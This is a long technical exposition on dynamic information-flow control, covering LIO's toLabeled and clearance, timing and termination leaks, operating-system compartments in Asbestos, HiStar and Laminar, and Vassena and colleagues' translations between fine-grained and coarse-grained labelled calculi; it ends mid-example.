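LIO's current label never falls within a scope, so long computations are prone to label creep. λChair avoids this when listing papers by leaving Bob's paper closed, but that only works for data the program doesn't need to read. The two-line program has to open `s` to negate it. For such cases, Stefan and colleagues provide `toLabeled`, which lets a program open the secret in a separate scope.

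### A separate scope for the secret

`toLabeled` takes a label ℓ and an action m:

```
toLabeled ℓ m      requires cur ⊑ ℓ
                   runs m, starting with the current label cur
                   requires that m ends at some label cur′ ⊑ ℓ
                   restores cur and returns m's result wrapped in ℓ
```

The caller chooses ℓ before m runs, as an upper bound on how sensitive the result may be. Any writes that m performs go through the usual checks, and they stay in effect afterwards. With `toLabeled`, the running program becomes:

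```
t <- toLabeled H (do
       s' <- unlabel s
       return (not s'))
writeLIORef r p
```

1. The current label is L, and L ⊑ H, so the block starts.
2. `unlabel s` raises the current label to H.
3. The block ends at H, which is within the bound. LIO wraps the result in the label H, names it `t` and restores the current label to L.
4. `writeLIORef r p` requires L ⊑ L, and the write goes ahead.

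Restoring the label is safe because `s'` exists only inside the block. The rest of the program has only `t`, which is closed, and opening it would raise the current label to H again. The outcome is the same as in λdFG, where `t` also has the label H and the write succeeds. But λdFG's monitor produces this outcome automatically, whereas the LIO programmer has to mark off the sensitive step and name its label.

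λChair needs `toLabeled` when an author changes part of a paper, such as the abstract, without sending the whole PDF again. The site has to fetch the old paper, merge in the changes and store the result. A first version, slightly simplified, looks like this:

```
partialUpdate id changes = do
  old    <- fetchPaperById id
  old'   <- unlabel old
  merged <- label (labelOf old) (merge changes old')
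  updatePaper id merged
```

If the paper has label A, the second line raises the current label to A, where it stays after the function returns. Suppose the request handler then tries to add one to a public count of revisions. The write fails, although the function told the handler nothing about the old paper. The repaired version opens the paper inside a block:

```
partialUpdate id changes = do
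  old    <- fetchPaperById id
  merged <- toLabeled (labelOf old) (do
              old' <- unlabel old
              return (merge changes old'))
  updatePaper id merged
```

The current label is now the same before and after the call, so the handler can update the public count. The code no longer calls `label` separately because `toLabeled` already returns a labelled value.

### Who chooses the result's label

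An early version of LIO did not require the label to be named in advance. Its `toLabeled'` took only the action and wrapped the result in the current label at the end of the block. In that version, however, `labelOf'` raised the current label to its join with the returned label. In the present version, `labelOf` leaves the current label unchanged.

Each version is safe, but a program that combines the old `toLabeled'` with the new `labelOf` can leak a secret. Stefan and colleagues demonstrate this with a program called `leakBool`. It uses three labels, L, H and T (top secret), with L ⊑ H ⊑ T:

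```
leakBool secret = do
  w <- toLabeled' (do
         s <- unlabel secret
         when s (raiseLabel T))
  return (labelOf w == T)
```

`raiseLabel T` labels an empty value T and then opens it. This raises the current label to T without reading any top-secret data. The program starts at L, and `secret` is a boolean labelled H.

| Step | `secret` is true | `secret` is false |
|---|---|---|
| current label after `unlabel` | H | H |
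| current label when the block ends | T | H |
| label of `w` | T | H |
| current label after the block | L | L |
| value that `leakBool` returns | true | false |

`w` is empty, and the secret is in its label. The program reads that label without opening `w`, while the current label is L. It can then write what it learns to a public reference.

Either version of LIO prevents the leak. With the old `labelOf'`, inspecting `w` raises the current label to T or H, so the program can no longer write the answer anywhere public. With the new `toLabeled`, the programmer has to name a label before the block opens the secret, so the label of `w` is the same in both runs and reveals nothing. If the programmer names T, `w` has the label T in both runs. If the programmer names H, the run with a true secret exceeds the bound, but `toLabeled` returns an error labeled H, so `w` still has the label H.

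Stefan and colleagues chose the second design because, in their experience with λChair and larger applications, being able to inspect labels without raising the current label outweighed the trouble of naming a bound. λChair's list of papers depends on this ability. With `labelOf'`, checking the label on Bob's paper would raise the handler's current label to A ⊔ B, and Alice would get no reply. Stefan and colleagues add that most of their applications were for the web and that the tradeoff could differ elsewhere. Vassena and colleagues use the older design in their coarse-grained calculus, which suits their translations because a translated program cannot always name a result's label in advance.

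### Errors inside the scope

If an exception could escape from a `toLabeled` block, it would leak information. Suppose a block opens a secret and throws an exception only if the secret is true, and the next line writes to a public reference. The write would happen only if the secret is false. An exception handler and a second `toLabeled` block around all of this code would then restore the current label to L, and the program could learn the secret by reading the reference.

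`toLabeled` therefore catches every exception and returns it inside a labelled value. The program continues, and the exception reappears only when code opens the value, by which time the current label has risen. `toLabeled` treats a block that exceeds its bound the same way, much as Breeze's brackets do.

The delay can hide failures. If the merge in `partialUpdate` reads something more sensitive than the paper's label, `toLabeled` returns an error wrapped in that label, and `updatePaper` stores it in the database as though it were a paper. Nobody notices until someone tries to read the paper. Stefan and colleagues say that such delays rarely caused trouble in their applications, but the team mostly used `toLabeled` blocks for code whose failures were easy to predict. To help with debugging, LIO attaches a record of the relevant function calls and labels to each failed check.

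### Clearance

While `toLabeled` limits how long the current label stays high, clearance limits how high it can rise. Clearance is a second label carried by the LIO monad, and LIO ensures that the current label can always flow to it. `unlabel` and `readLIORef` fail if they would raise the current label above the clearance. A program also can't create a labelled value or write to a reference whose label is above its clearance. Code may lower its clearance as far as the current label but may never raise it. When a `toLabeled` block ends, LIO restores both the current label and the clearance.

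Code that can open any secret can leak it through covert channels, which are side effects of a computation that the monitor doesn't check, such as how long it takes. Suppose an outside developer supplies λChair with a better merge function and also submits a paper to the conference. The function could open a rival's paper inside a `toLabeled` block and delay the reply by an amount that depends on the text. No label check fails, because the function writes nothing. If the site sets the clearance to the label of the user's browser, the function can't open the rival's paper. It can still leak data through timing, but only data that its user was already allowed to read.

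The restriction on writing protects against later changes of policy. Malicious code might make a correctly labelled copy of a document and wait until its user becomes co-chair. The user could then read the copy even if someone had deleted the original. Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues apply clearance to new objects for this reason in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, and LIO takes its notion of clearance from HiStar.

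Clearance also protects programs from libraries they don't trust. Hriţcu and colleagues describe "poison pill" attacks, in which a library disables its caller by raising the caller's label. For example, a request handler might call a library to format a date, and the library might open an unrelated top-secret value. Nothing leaks, but the handler is now stuck at T and can't reply to its user.

The handler can defend itself with `withClearance`, which combines the two devices:

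```
withClearance c m = toLabeled c (do
  lowerClearance c
  m)
```

If c is the browser's label, the library's attempt to open the top-secret value fails inside the block. The handler gets back a labelled value that contains an error. Opening this value raises the current label no higher than the browser's label, so the handler can catch the error and still reply.

An earlier version of exception handling in LIO allowed this attack. If a block exceeded its bound and then threw an exception, opening the result raised the caller's label to the level the block had reached. If that level was above the caller's clearance, the caller couldn't catch the exception. The later version replaces the exception with a generic error at the label the caller named, which sets a limit in advance on how far the caller's label can rise. The replacement also hides the original error message, which makes debugging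 harder.

### When the secret scope never finishes

The code after a `toLabeled` block can't start until the block finishes. If the block opens a secret and loops forever when the secret is true, a public write on the next line happens only when the secret is false. Termination-insensitive noninterference permits this leak. Without `toLabeled`, the leak wouldn't occur, because opening the secret would leave the current label at H and the public write would fail.

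*Addressing covert termination and timing channels in concurrent information flow systems* (2012), by Stefan, Russo and colleagues, examines how much an attacker can gain from this. In the version that Buiras (2016), in *Securing functional programs with floating-label information-flow control*, reprints, a program guesses a secret number one value at a time:

```
for each i from 0 upwards:
  toLabeled H (open the secret; if it equals i, loop forever)
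  write "It is not i" to a public channel
```

If the secret is 4, the channel shows that it is not 0, 1, 2 or 3, and then produces no more output. A 16-bit secret can take 65,536 values, and each extra bit doubles the number of guesses. Askarov and colleagues proved in 2008 that no attack of this kind on a sequential program can reliably recover a secret in time polynomial in the secret's length. Designers of sequential systems have therefore tended to accept the leak.

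Threads make the attack practical. The program can start one thread for each bit of the secret, so a 16-bit number needs only 16 threads. Each thread has only two values to try, and if one gets stuck, the others keep running.

Threads also allow a leak called an internal timing channel, which can occur even when every block finishes. Suppose one thread runs a `toLabeled` block that sleeps for five seconds if a secret is true, and after the block finishes, the thread writes "True" to a public channel. A second thread sleeps for one second and writes "False" to the same channel. "True" will usually appear last if the secret is true and first if it is false, so an observer can infer the secret from the order of the messages without a clock.

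Both attacks rely on public code waiting for secret code to finish. The 2012 design therefore removes `toLabeled` and splits its work between two operations, which the released library calls `lFork` and `lWait`:

```
lFork ℓ m          requires cur ⊑ ℓ
                   starts m in a new thread with its own current label
                   returns at once with a handle, labelled ℓ

lWait h            for a handle h labelled ℓ
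                   raises cur to cur ⊔ ℓ
                   then waits for the thread and returns its result
```

(As with `toLabeled`, ℓ must also be within the clearance.) The running program changes by one word:

```
t <- lFork H (do
       s' <- unlabel s
       return (not s'))
writeLIORef r p
```

The write no longer depends on what happens in the new thread, even if that thread runs forever. If the program calls `lWait t` before the write, the current label rises to H before the waiting begins, and the write fails whether or not the thread finishes. So a program can detect that secret work has finished only after it can no longer write that fact anywhere public. Threads are lightweight in Haskell, so starting one for each sensitive step is practical.

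With this change, LIO satisfies termination-sensitive noninterference, a stronger guarantee that also covers programs that never finish. λChair uses this concurrent version of the library.

Threads can still communicate through shared boxes that hold at most one value. Taking a value also writes to the box, because it leaves the box empty, and putting a value in also reads the box, because the thread has to wait until the box is empty. LIO therefore requires the box's label to be at or above the current label for both operations, and raises the current label to the box's label afterwards. If LIO treated taking as only a read, a thread at H could empty a public box when a secret was true, and a thread at L could detect that it was empty.

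According to Hackage's *LIO.Concurrent*, when a thread exceeds its declared label in the released library, `lWait` throws an exception and may raise the waiting thread's label. If the label rises above the waiting thread's clearance, that thread can't catch the exception, and a malicious thread could trigger this deliberately. The library offers `timedlWait` as an alternative, which kills a thread that hasn't produced a readable result within a set time and throws only exceptions the caller can catch. Because killing a thread affects its result, the caller must be able to both read and write at the result's label.

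Other timing leaks come from below the level at which LIO checks labels. Buiras describes an attack that uses the processor's cache, a small fast memory that threads share. A thread that computes on secret data can change what is in the cache and so slow down a public thread. If the scheduler switches threads after a fixed time, the slowdown can change the order of public writes. Switching after a fixed number of instructions instead prevents the attack on a single processor.

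Haskell delays computations by default, which causes a similar leak. Once one thread has computed a delayed value, other threads that share it get the answer immediately. A secret thread can therefore speed up a public one by computing the value first. Buiras proposes limiting this sharing between threads, but leaves the implementation to future work.

An outside observer who can time the program's outputs is harder to stop. The 2012 design limits this leak by releasing outputs on a schedule, such as one every millisecond. If the program has no output ready at the scheduled time, the interval doubles. The observer learns something from each change of schedule, but the total leak grows only polylogarithmically with the running time.

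### Compartments in operating systems

Label creep was already a problem for operating systems with one label per process, such as Asbestos. A web server could start a separate process for each user, but thousands of processes use a lot of memory. Efstathopoulos and colleagues designed event processes to keep users apart with less memory.

A server on Asbestos sets itself up as an ordinary process, then makes a system call that permanently freezes it. When a message arrives for a new user, the kernel creates an event process that starts with its own copy of the frozen process's labels. It shares the frozen process's memory, except for private copies of any pages it changes. Alice's data raises only the label of her event process, and a later message for Bob goes to a different event process. The kernel's basic record for an event process takes 44 bytes, compared with 320 for the smallest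 ordinary process, and the prototype web server needs about 1.5 pages of memory per user.

Event processes in the same server have separate labels and memory, but they don't run independently. If one waits forever for a message, the others wait too, much as code after a `toLabeled` block waits for the block to finish.

Asbestos also has a counterpart to clearance. Each process has a send label, which records what it has received so far, and a receive label, which sets the maximum it will accept. The kernel delivers a message only if the sender's send label can flow to the receiver's receive label. Delivery then raises the receiver's send label to the join of the two send labels. A process can set a stricter limit on each port where it receives messages. A mail reader that opens an attachment in an untrusted program can thus refuse heavily tainted messages from that program while still accepting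 tainted data from the file system.

In HiStar, threads raise their own labels explicitly, up to their clearance. Zeldovich and colleagues use this to confine ClamAV, a virus scanner with more than 40,000 lines of code. A 110-line program called `wrap` creates a new kind of taint and starts the scanner with it. The scanner can read the user's files and run helper programs, but neither it nor its helpers can send anything to the network or to the program that downloads virus updates. Only `wrap` can remove the taint and report the scanner's findings to the user, so the privacy of the files depends on `wrap` rather than on the scanner.

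HiStar's gates let a thread move between such compartments. A gate is a fixed entry point into other code and can hold privileges that a thread acquires on entering. Before calling a service through a gate, a thread can create a return gate that holds the thread's own privileges, which it recovers on returning. If those privileges include the right to remove a taint, the thread can lower its label again. `toLabeled` needs no such right, because the secret stays in the block or inside a labelled value.

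In Laminar, the Java system with security regions, each thread has one set of labels, as a process does in an operating system. Individual Java objects and files have labels too. A modified Java virtual machine checks the objects, and a Linux security module checks the files. If code in a security region violates a rule, the region's exception handler runs at the region's label. Laminar suppresses any exception the handler doesn't catch, whereas LIO keeps it for the code that opens the result. Stefan and colleagues point out that a programmer could build Laminar's regions in LIO from `toLabeled` and `withClearance`.

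*Practical Fine-Grained Information Flow Control Using Laminar* (Porter, Bond and colleagues, 2014) replaces the regions with security methods. Any method that a security method calls also becomes one. For example, a calendar program can read Alice's and Bob's appointments in a security method and look for a time when both are free. To show the result on an unlabelled screen, it needs code that Alice and Bob have each authorized to remove their labels. Porter and colleagues added such policies to four existing applications by changing less than 10% of the code. They also fixed a leak in the original Laminar caused by the combination of termination and threads, but some timing channels remain.

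## Translating fine-grained programs into coarse-grained ones

Programmers have to decide where to put `toLabeled` blocks in LIO and which code to put behind a gate in HiStar. Vassena and colleagues show how to automate such decisions. Their procedure translates any program in the fine-grained calculus λdFG into a program in a coarse-grained calculus, λdCG, that computes the same results with the same labels. A second procedure translates in the other direction.

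The team presented both translations in 2019 at POPL, a conference on programming languages. The proofs take about 4,000 lines of Agda, which checks every step. In a 2023 monograph, Vassena and colleagues extend the calculi and both translations to references whose labels can change, bringing the Agda code to about 6,900 lines. They conclude that fine-grained and coarse-grained dynamic systems are "equally expressive", a technical term in programming language theory.

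### What "equally expressive" means

Almost any two general-purpose languages can compute the same functions, so comparing what they can compute does not separate them. Felleisen, in *On the Expressive Power of Programming Languages*, instead compares languages by how much of a program has to change when a programmer gives up one of its constructs. Take a language that has `while` loops but no `repeat` loops. A programmer loses very little, because

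```
repeat s until e      becomes      s; while not e do s
```

The same pattern works for every `s` and `e`, and the rest of the program doesn't change. If the language loses assignment instead, a programmer generally has to pass the contents of memory into and out of every function that might use them, so code far from the original assignment changes too. Felleisen calls a construct macro-expressible if a fixed pattern can replace it, with the translations of its parts filling the gaps in the pattern.

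Felleisen's definition compares a language with a smaller version of itself. Vassena and colleagues apply the same standard to two separate languages, so each construct of λdFG translates to a single fixed pattern in λdCG. The translated program must also produce the same results and leave the same contents in memory as the original, with the same labels on both.

Restricting the translation to fixed patterns makes the result more informative. In the two-line program that LIO stopped, a translator that analysed the whole program could have moved the public write ahead of the step that opens the secret. That would have shown the value of the analysis but nothing about coarse-grained systems. A fixed pattern for `r := p`, however, has to work wherever the write occurs.

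### How λdCG differs from LIO

λdCG is a small model of LIO without clearance, exceptions or threads. It evaluates a function's argument before the call, as λdFG does but Haskell does not.

The translation uses LIO's older `toLabeled` and `labelOf`, so a block's result gets the label that is current when the block ends. In λdFG, if `x` has label H and `y` has the top-secret label T, then `if s then x else y` returns an H value when `s` is true and a T value when `s` is false. If the programmer had to name the block's label in advance, it could match only one of these.

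The operations on references also change. In LIO, a program writes a plain value to a reference. In λdCG, it writes a labelled one:

```
new w        for w labelled ℓ, requires cur ⊑ ℓ
             returns a new reference, labelled ℓ, to the contents of w

r := w       for r labelled ℓ and w labelled ℓ₂,
             requires ℓ₂ ⊑ ℓ and cur ⊑ ℓ
             replaces the contents of r with those of w
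```

Because the new contents arrive in a wrapper of their own, λdCG has to check that label as well as the current label.

### A wrapper for every value

Every value in λdFG has a label, but in λdCG only labelled values do. The translation therefore wraps everything. Let cg(·) stand for the coarse-grained translation of a type, a value or an expression. `Labeled τ` is the type of labelled values that contain a τ, and `LIO τ` is the type of actions that return a τ. The types translate as follows:

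```
empty value    cg(unit)      =  Labeled unit
pair           cg(τ₁ × τ₂)   =  Labeled (cg(τ₁) × cg(τ₂))
tagged value   cg(τ₁ + τ₂)   =  Labeled (cg(τ₁) + cg(τ₂))
function       cg(τ₁ → τ₂)   =  Labeled (cg(τ₁) → LIO cg(τ₂))
reference      cg(Ref τ)     =  Labeled (Ref cg(τ))
```

Values follow the same scheme, so `true@H` becomes `Labeled H true`. The pair `(true@H, false@L)@L` becomes

```
Labeled L (Labeled H true, Labeled L false)
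```

Functions also change because λdCG allows only actions to read or write memory, whereas any function body in λdFG may do so. A translated function therefore takes a labelled argument and returns an LIO action, which produces the result when it runs.

### A block for every expression

Each expression translates to an action that runs inside its own `toLabeled` block. The block wraps the result in a label and restores the current label afterwards, so opening a secret in one expression has no effect on the next. Assignment needs two blocks.

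Between `toLabeled` blocks, the current label serves the same purpose as λdFG's program-counter label, pc. Within a block, it rises as the code opens labeled values. At the end of the block, it equals the label that λdFG would have given the result, and `toLabeled` attaches it to the result.

The simplest cases are constants and variables:

```
cg(c)   =   toLabeled (return c)

cg(x)   =   toLabeled (unlabel x)
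```

The translation of a constant doesn't call `unlabel`, so the current label is still pc when the block ends, and the result gets the label pc, as in λdFG. For a variable with label ℓ, `unlabel` raises the current label from pc to pc ⊔ ℓ. The block then labels the result pc ⊔ ℓ, as λdFG's variable rule does, and restores the current label to pc.

To build a pair, the translated code runs the two components in turn and puts their results in the pair without opening either. The current label doesn't rise, so a public pair can have a secret component. To take out the first component, the code opens the pair and then the component, so the result gets the join of both labels.

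Case analysis has to open something before it can choose a branch:

```
cg(case(e, x.e₁, x.e₂))  =
  toLabeled (do
    lv  ← cg(e)
    v   ← unlabel lv
    lv′ ← case(v, x.cg(e₁), x.cg(e₂))
    unlabel lv′)
```

The first line runs the condition, which returns a labelled value, `lv`. Opening `lv` raises the current label to pc ⊔ ℓ, where ℓ is the condition's label. The chosen branch then runs at pc ⊔ ℓ, as it would in λdFG, and returns another labelled value, `lv′`. The last line opens `lv′` because the outer block will wrap the result, which would otherwise have two wrappers.

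### Evaluating the argument first

The pattern for applying a function to an argument is similar, but the order of its lines matters:

```
cg(e₁ e₂)  =
  toLabeled (do
    lv₁ ← cg(e₁)
    lv₂ ← cg(e₂)
    v₁  ← unlabel lv₁
    lv  ← v₁ lv₂
    unlabel lv)
```

The translated code computes the function, then the argument, and only then opens the function. This order matches λdFG, where the argument runs under pc and only the function's body runs under the join of pc and the function's label. If the translated code opened a secret function before computing the argument, the argument would run at H.

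Suppose `f` and `g` are two public functions, and take this program:

```
(if s then f else g) (r := p)
```

The argument is a public write that happens whichever function the program chooses. λdFG allows the write because it evaluates `r := p` with pc at L. The translation above also allows it, because it has not yet unlabeled the function when the write happens. If the third line came before the second, the current label would already be H, and λdCG would stop the write.

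The translation also leaves the argument unopened. When the translated `(λx.()) y` runs with `y` secret, the function receives `lv₂` as a labelled value and never opens it, so the current label stays at L. The result is `Labeled L ()`, which matches λdFG's `()@L`.

### Assignment in two blocks

Assignment is the one expression here whose translation ends with a separate block for its result:

```
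cg(e₁ := e₂)  =
  do
    toLabeled (do
      lr ← cg(e₁)
      lv ← cg(e₂)
      r  ← unlabel lr
      r := lv)
    toLabeled (return ())
```

The first block performs the write. As before, ℓ is the cell's label, ℓ₁ the label of the reference as a value, and ℓ₂ the label of the new contents. Opening `lr` raises the current label to pc ⊔ ℓ₁, which equals ℓ₁ by λdFG's invariant. λdCG's write then requires ℓ₂ ⊑ ℓ and ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ, which are the two checks from λdFG.

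The second block exists only to return an empty value labeled pc, the label λdFG gives the result of a write. If the program used a secret to choose between two secret cells, the first block would end at H, and its empty result would be labeled H even though pc is L. The translation discards that result and uses the one from the second block, which starts at the restored label and opens no labeled values, so its empty value is labeled pc.

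Creating a reference and reading one each take one block. In the monograph, Vassena and colleagues use the same patterns for references with changeable labels and change only the underlying operations.

### A secret branch, step by step

Take `if s then p else q`, where `s` is the secret input `true@H` and `p` is the public input `false@L`. Here `q` is another public input, `true@L`, and pc starts at L. Since `if` is a kind of case analysis, the patterns for case analysis and variables give the whole translation:

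```
toLabeled (do                              block 1
  lv  ← toLabeled (unlabel s)              block 2
  v   ← unlabel lv
  lv′ ← if v then toLabeled (unlabel p)    block 3
             else toLabeled (unlabel q)    block 4
  unlabel lv′)
```

The text contains four blocks, one for the `if` and one for each variable. A run executes three of them, because it takes only one branch. With `s` true, the run goes like this:

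| Step | Current label afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| block 1 starts | L | |
| block 2 starts and opens `s` | H | `true` |
| block 2 ends | L | `lv` is `Labeled H true` |
| block 1 opens `lv` | H | `v` is `true` |
| block 3 starts and opens `p` | H | `false` |
| block 3 ends | H | `lv′` is `Labeled H false` |
| block 1 opens `lv′` | H | `false` |
| block 1 ends | L | the result is `Labeled H false` |

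The current label starts and ends at L, and the result is labeled H. In λdFG, the same expression returns `false@H` and leaves pc at L.

Block 2 restores L when it ends, but block 3 restores H, because H was the current label when block 3 started. That is also why `p` enters block 3 with the label L and comes out with H. The value of `p` is public, but the program's choice of `p` over `q` depends on `s`. If `s` is false, block 4 runs instead of block 3 and the result is `Labeled H true`, with the same current label at every step.

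The run opens `s`, wraps it and immediately opens it again. A programmer writing this by hand would need only one block:

```
toLabeled (do
  v ← unlabel s
  if v then unlabel p else unlabel q)
```

The repetition comes from the translation's fixed patterns. The pattern for `if` has to work for any condition, including one that opens several secrets and writes to memory, so it always puts the condition in its own block.

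The same patterns keep the two-line program `let t = not s in r := p` from failing. The argument `not s` runs in its own `toLabeled` block. The current label rises to H inside the block and returns to L afterwards, and `t` becomes `Labeled H false`. Opening the function leaves the current label at L because the function is public. The body never opens `t`, so the check on the write compares L with L and succeeds. The hand-written LIO version has one `toLabeled` block, while the translation has about ten.

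### The theorem

A λdCG run starts with a current label and may finish with a different one, so the notation for λdCG includes the current label between the store and the expression. The main theorem covers every well-typed expression e:

> if θ, pc ⊢ ⟨Σ, e⟩ ⇓ ⟨Σ′, v⟩ in λdFG,
> then cg(θ) ⊢ ⟨cg(Σ), pc, cg(e)⟩ ⇓ ⟨cg(Σ′), pc, cg(v)⟩ in λdCG.

By the theorem, if e finishes with the value v in the fine-grained calculus, then its translation, given translated inputs and memory, finishes with cg(v), the translation of v. The final memory is the translation of λdFG's final memory, and the current label is pc at the start and end of the translated run. Since cg(v) wraps the value in its λdFG label, the theorem guarantees that the translation preserves the label as well as the value.

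The proof goes through λdFG's rules one at a time and assumes that the theorem holds for the smaller expressions inside. For case analysis, by this assumption, cg(e) returns the condition in its label ℓ and leaves the current label at pc. Opening the condition raises the current label to pc ⊔ ℓ. By the assumption again, the branch returns its result in some label ℓ′ and leaves the current label at pc ⊔ ℓ. Since pc ⊔ ℓ ⊑ ℓ′ by λdFG's invariant, opening the result raises the current label to exactly ℓ′. The outer block then wraps the value in ℓ′ and restores pc.

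The patterns use helper variables such as `lv`, and a function created while these are in scope would store them in its environment. The original λdFG function has no such variables, so the two environments would no longer correspond. Vassena and colleagues therefore add an operation that drops named variables from the environment. They note that they could have avoided this operation by complicating the theorem.

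λdCG is therefore at least as permissive as λdFG, in the sense that every program that runs to the end in λdFG has a counterpart that runs to the end in λdCG. λdCG can label particular values as well as keep a current label, and the translation uses those labels to record everything that the current label would otherwise lose. The old argument for fine-grained systems was based on the correct assumption that a single current label holds less information than a label on every value, but λdCG is not limited to the current label.

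### Checking that the labels still protect something

A translation could preserve every result and still be useless for security. If it labeled every value L, including secrets, the translated program would still compute the right answers for ordinary calculations, but λdCG would never stop it and so would not protect any data.

This particular trick would not satisfy the theorem, because programs in λdFG can inspect labels, and one that inspected a secret's label would get L instead of H. Vassena and colleagues still add a second safeguard, following Rajani and Garg (2018), who used it in *Types for Information Flow Control* for systems that check labels before a program runs. The safeguard matters more in those systems because their programs cannot inspect labels.

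The safeguard is a new proof that λdFG satisfies termination-insensitive noninterference. λdFG already has a direct proof, but the new one relies on λdCG's noninterference theorem and on the translation. It takes two λdFG runs of the same expression, with inputs that differ only in their secrets, and has four steps:

1. By the main theorem, the two translated runs also finish, with the translated results.
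2. The translated inputs still differ only in their secrets, because each value keeps its label.
3. λdCG's noninterference theorem applies to the translated runs, so their final states look the same to anyone who can see only public data.
4. The original λdFG results and memories must then look the same too.

The hypothetical translation fails at the second step. A public observer can't distinguish `true@H` from `false@H` but can distinguish `Labeled L true` from `Labeled L false`, so λdCG's theorem would no longer apply.

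The last step needs a separate argument when pc is H. λdCG's definition of equivalence doesn't compare final values when the current label is secret, so the third step doesn't show that the two results are equivalent. They are still equivalent, because λdFG's invariant guarantees that any result computed under H is secret, and two secret values always count as equivalent.

### Smaller compartments

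Operating-system researchers had long supposed that splitting a system into small enough compartments could avoid label creep. Event processes in Asbestos apply this idea to a server's users, and HiStar's gates apply it to services. Rajani and Garg raise the same possibility for programming languages, where a program made of extremely small computations might recover the precision of fine-grained labels.

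The translation gives every expression its own compartment. Vassena and colleagues say that it formally confirms the operating-system hypothesis and describe it as a naive algorithm for splitting a program up. But they confirm it for a calculus, where compartments have no overhead and can be as small as a single variable. An operating system cannot divide a process so finely. Even so, smaller compartments can make a coarse-grained system more precise, provided it can restore the old label when a compartment finishes and keep the result closed.

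Vassena and colleagues also suggest that developers could automatically translate existing programs written for a fine-grained system and run them on a coarse-grained one such as LIO. They cite Co-Inflow, a coarse-grained extension of Java by Xiang and Chong (2021), as already relying on similar compilation.

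## Translating coarse-grained programs into fine-grained ones

Translating a λdCG program into λdFG is harder than the reverse because most λdCG values have no label of their own, while every λdFG value has one. A translator can't fill in all the missing labels beforehand, since many depend on the inputs and on which secrets the program opens during the run.

The translation also can't use a label lower than the real one, because programs in λdCG can inspect labels at run time. If `labelOf` returns H in the original program, it has to return H in the translated one. Rajani and Garg could use the lowest label in the lattice and recover the real one in the proof, but their similar translation was for systems that check labels before a program runs.

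Vassena and colleagues therefore reproduce exactly the labels that a λdCG program can inspect, which are the current label and the labels on labelled values and references. They leave all other labels to λdFG's monitor, which computes them at run time. The original program can't inspect those labels because they don't exist in λdCG.

### Pairs and suspended actions

Let fg(·) stand for the fine-grained translation. Most types keep their shape, and only the two that are specific to λdCG change:

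```
empty value      fg(unit)       =  unit
pair             fg(τ₁ × τ₂)    =  fg(τ₁) × fg(τ₂)
function         fg(τ₁ → τ₂)    =  fg(τ₁) → fg(τ₂)
reference        fg(Ref τ)      =  Ref fg(τ)
labelled value   fg(Labeled τ)  =  Label × fg(τ)
action           fg(LIO τ)      =  unit → fg(τ)
```

A labelled value becomes an ordinary pair of a label and the content. An action becomes a function that takes the empty value and does nothing until the program calls it. The delay is necessary because an action in λdCG has no effect until it runs, whereas λdFG would perform a write as soon as it evaluated the expression.

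The translation of a value depends on the current label, because that is what protects unlabelled data in λdCG. Write fg(v, pc) for the translation of v when the current label is pc. Every part of v without a label of its own gets the label pc:

```
fg(true, L)            =  true@L
fg(Labeled H true, L)  =  (H@H, true@H)@L
```

The pair stores the label separately, even though `true@H` already has the label H, because λdFG raises a value's own label when the program looks the value up under a higher program-counter label. Suppose a λdCG program has raised its current label to H and then inspects the label of `Labeled L true`. The result is L. If the translation had represented this value as just `true@L`, the lookup under H would produce `true@H`, and `labelOf` would return H. In the pair, the label L is data, and a lookup under H makes it secret but doesn't change it, so the program still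 gets L.

### Raising the program-counter label on purpose

Pure code translates construct by construct, so a pair translates to a pair and an `if` to an `if`. Actions take more work to translate. In the patterns below, `x ← e₁; e₂` is a bind, a step of a `do` block that runs e₁, names its result x and then runs e₂. Each pattern on the right is the body of a suspended function, and `fg(e) ()` calls that function.

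```
fg(return e)       =  fg(e)

fg(unlabel e)      =  let x = fg(e) in
                      taint(fst(x), snd(x))

fg(x ← e₁; e₂)     =  let x = fg(e₁) () in
                      taint(labelOf(x), fg(e₂) ())

fg(toLabeled e)    =  let x = fg(e) () in
                      (labelOf(x), x)

fg(labelOf e)      =  fst(fg(e))

fg(getLabel)       =  getLabel
```

The operation `taint(e₁, e₂)` computes a label from e₁, raises the program-counter label to include it, and evaluates e₂ there. Afterwards, the program-counter label returns to its old value:

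```
taint    if    θ, pc ⊢ e₁ ⇓ ℓ@ℓ′    and  ℓ′ ⊑ pc ⊔ ℓ
         and   θ, pc ⊔ ℓ ⊢ e₂ ⇓ v
         then  θ, pc ⊢ taint(e₁, e₂) ⇓ v
```

The check on ℓ′ prevents a leak through the choice of label. Without it, a program could use a secret to choose between L and H, taint a public value with the chosen label, and recover the secret from the result's label.

(Vassena and colleagues print this rule with ℓ in both places where pc ⊔ ℓ stands above. The versions agree whenever pc ⊑ ℓ, as in the examples below. Under the printed rule, however, a translated program running at H could not open a public value, although the original could. Their explanation of the translation has the label rise to pc ⊔ ℓ.)

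When `unlabel` is applied to the secret input `s`, which translates to `(H@H, true@H)@L`, the pattern reads the label H from the first component and looks up the second component under H, giving `true@H`. In λdCG, the same step returns `true` and leaves the current label at H.

For every action that returns v and leaves the current label at pc′, the translated action returns a version of v whose outermost label is pc′. λdFG always restores its program-counter label after a call, so the translation uses the result's label to record how far the current label rose.

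### What goes wrong in bind without taint

The translation of bind has to read that label from the first action's result and apply it to everything that follows. λdFG wouldn't do so by itself. A `let` is a function call, and the label of an argument doesn't affect the program-counter label. This short λdCG program, started at L, makes the difference visible:

```
do
  s′ ← unlabel s
  getLabel
```

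The first line raises the current label to H, so `getLabel` returns H. Suppose the translation of bind left out `taint` and simply ran the second action after the first:

```
let s′ = (open s) in getLabel
```

Here `(open s)` abbreviates the translation of `unlabel s`. It returns `true@H`, but the program-counter label is back at L by the time the program reaches `getLabel`. With `taint`, the second action runs under H:

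```
let s′ = (open s) in taint(labelOf(s′), getLabel)
```

| | λdCG | λdFG without `taint` | λdFG with `taint` |
|---|---|---|---|
| label in force after opening `s` | H | L | H |
| answer from `getLabel` | H | L | H |

Without `taint`, a program could finish in both languages but return different results. The fine-grained monitor can securely stay at L because nothing after the first line uses `s′`. This makes it more precise than λdCG, and the translation has to remove that precision to reproduce the original program's behavior.

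The two-line program loses precision in the same way. Its hand-written coarse-grained version stops at the write `r := p`. In the translation of that version, `taint` keeps the program-counter label at H after the program opens `s`, so looking up `r` gives `0_L@H`. The reference check then requires H ⊑ L, which does not hold, so λdFG stops a harmless write that it allows in the version written directly for λdFG.

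### Restoring the label and using references

The pattern for `toLabeled` contains no `taint`, because λdCG restores the current label at the end of a block and λdFG restores the program-counter label automatically. The pattern only has to store the result together with its label. Take the repaired version of the two-line program:

```
do
  t ← toLabeled (do
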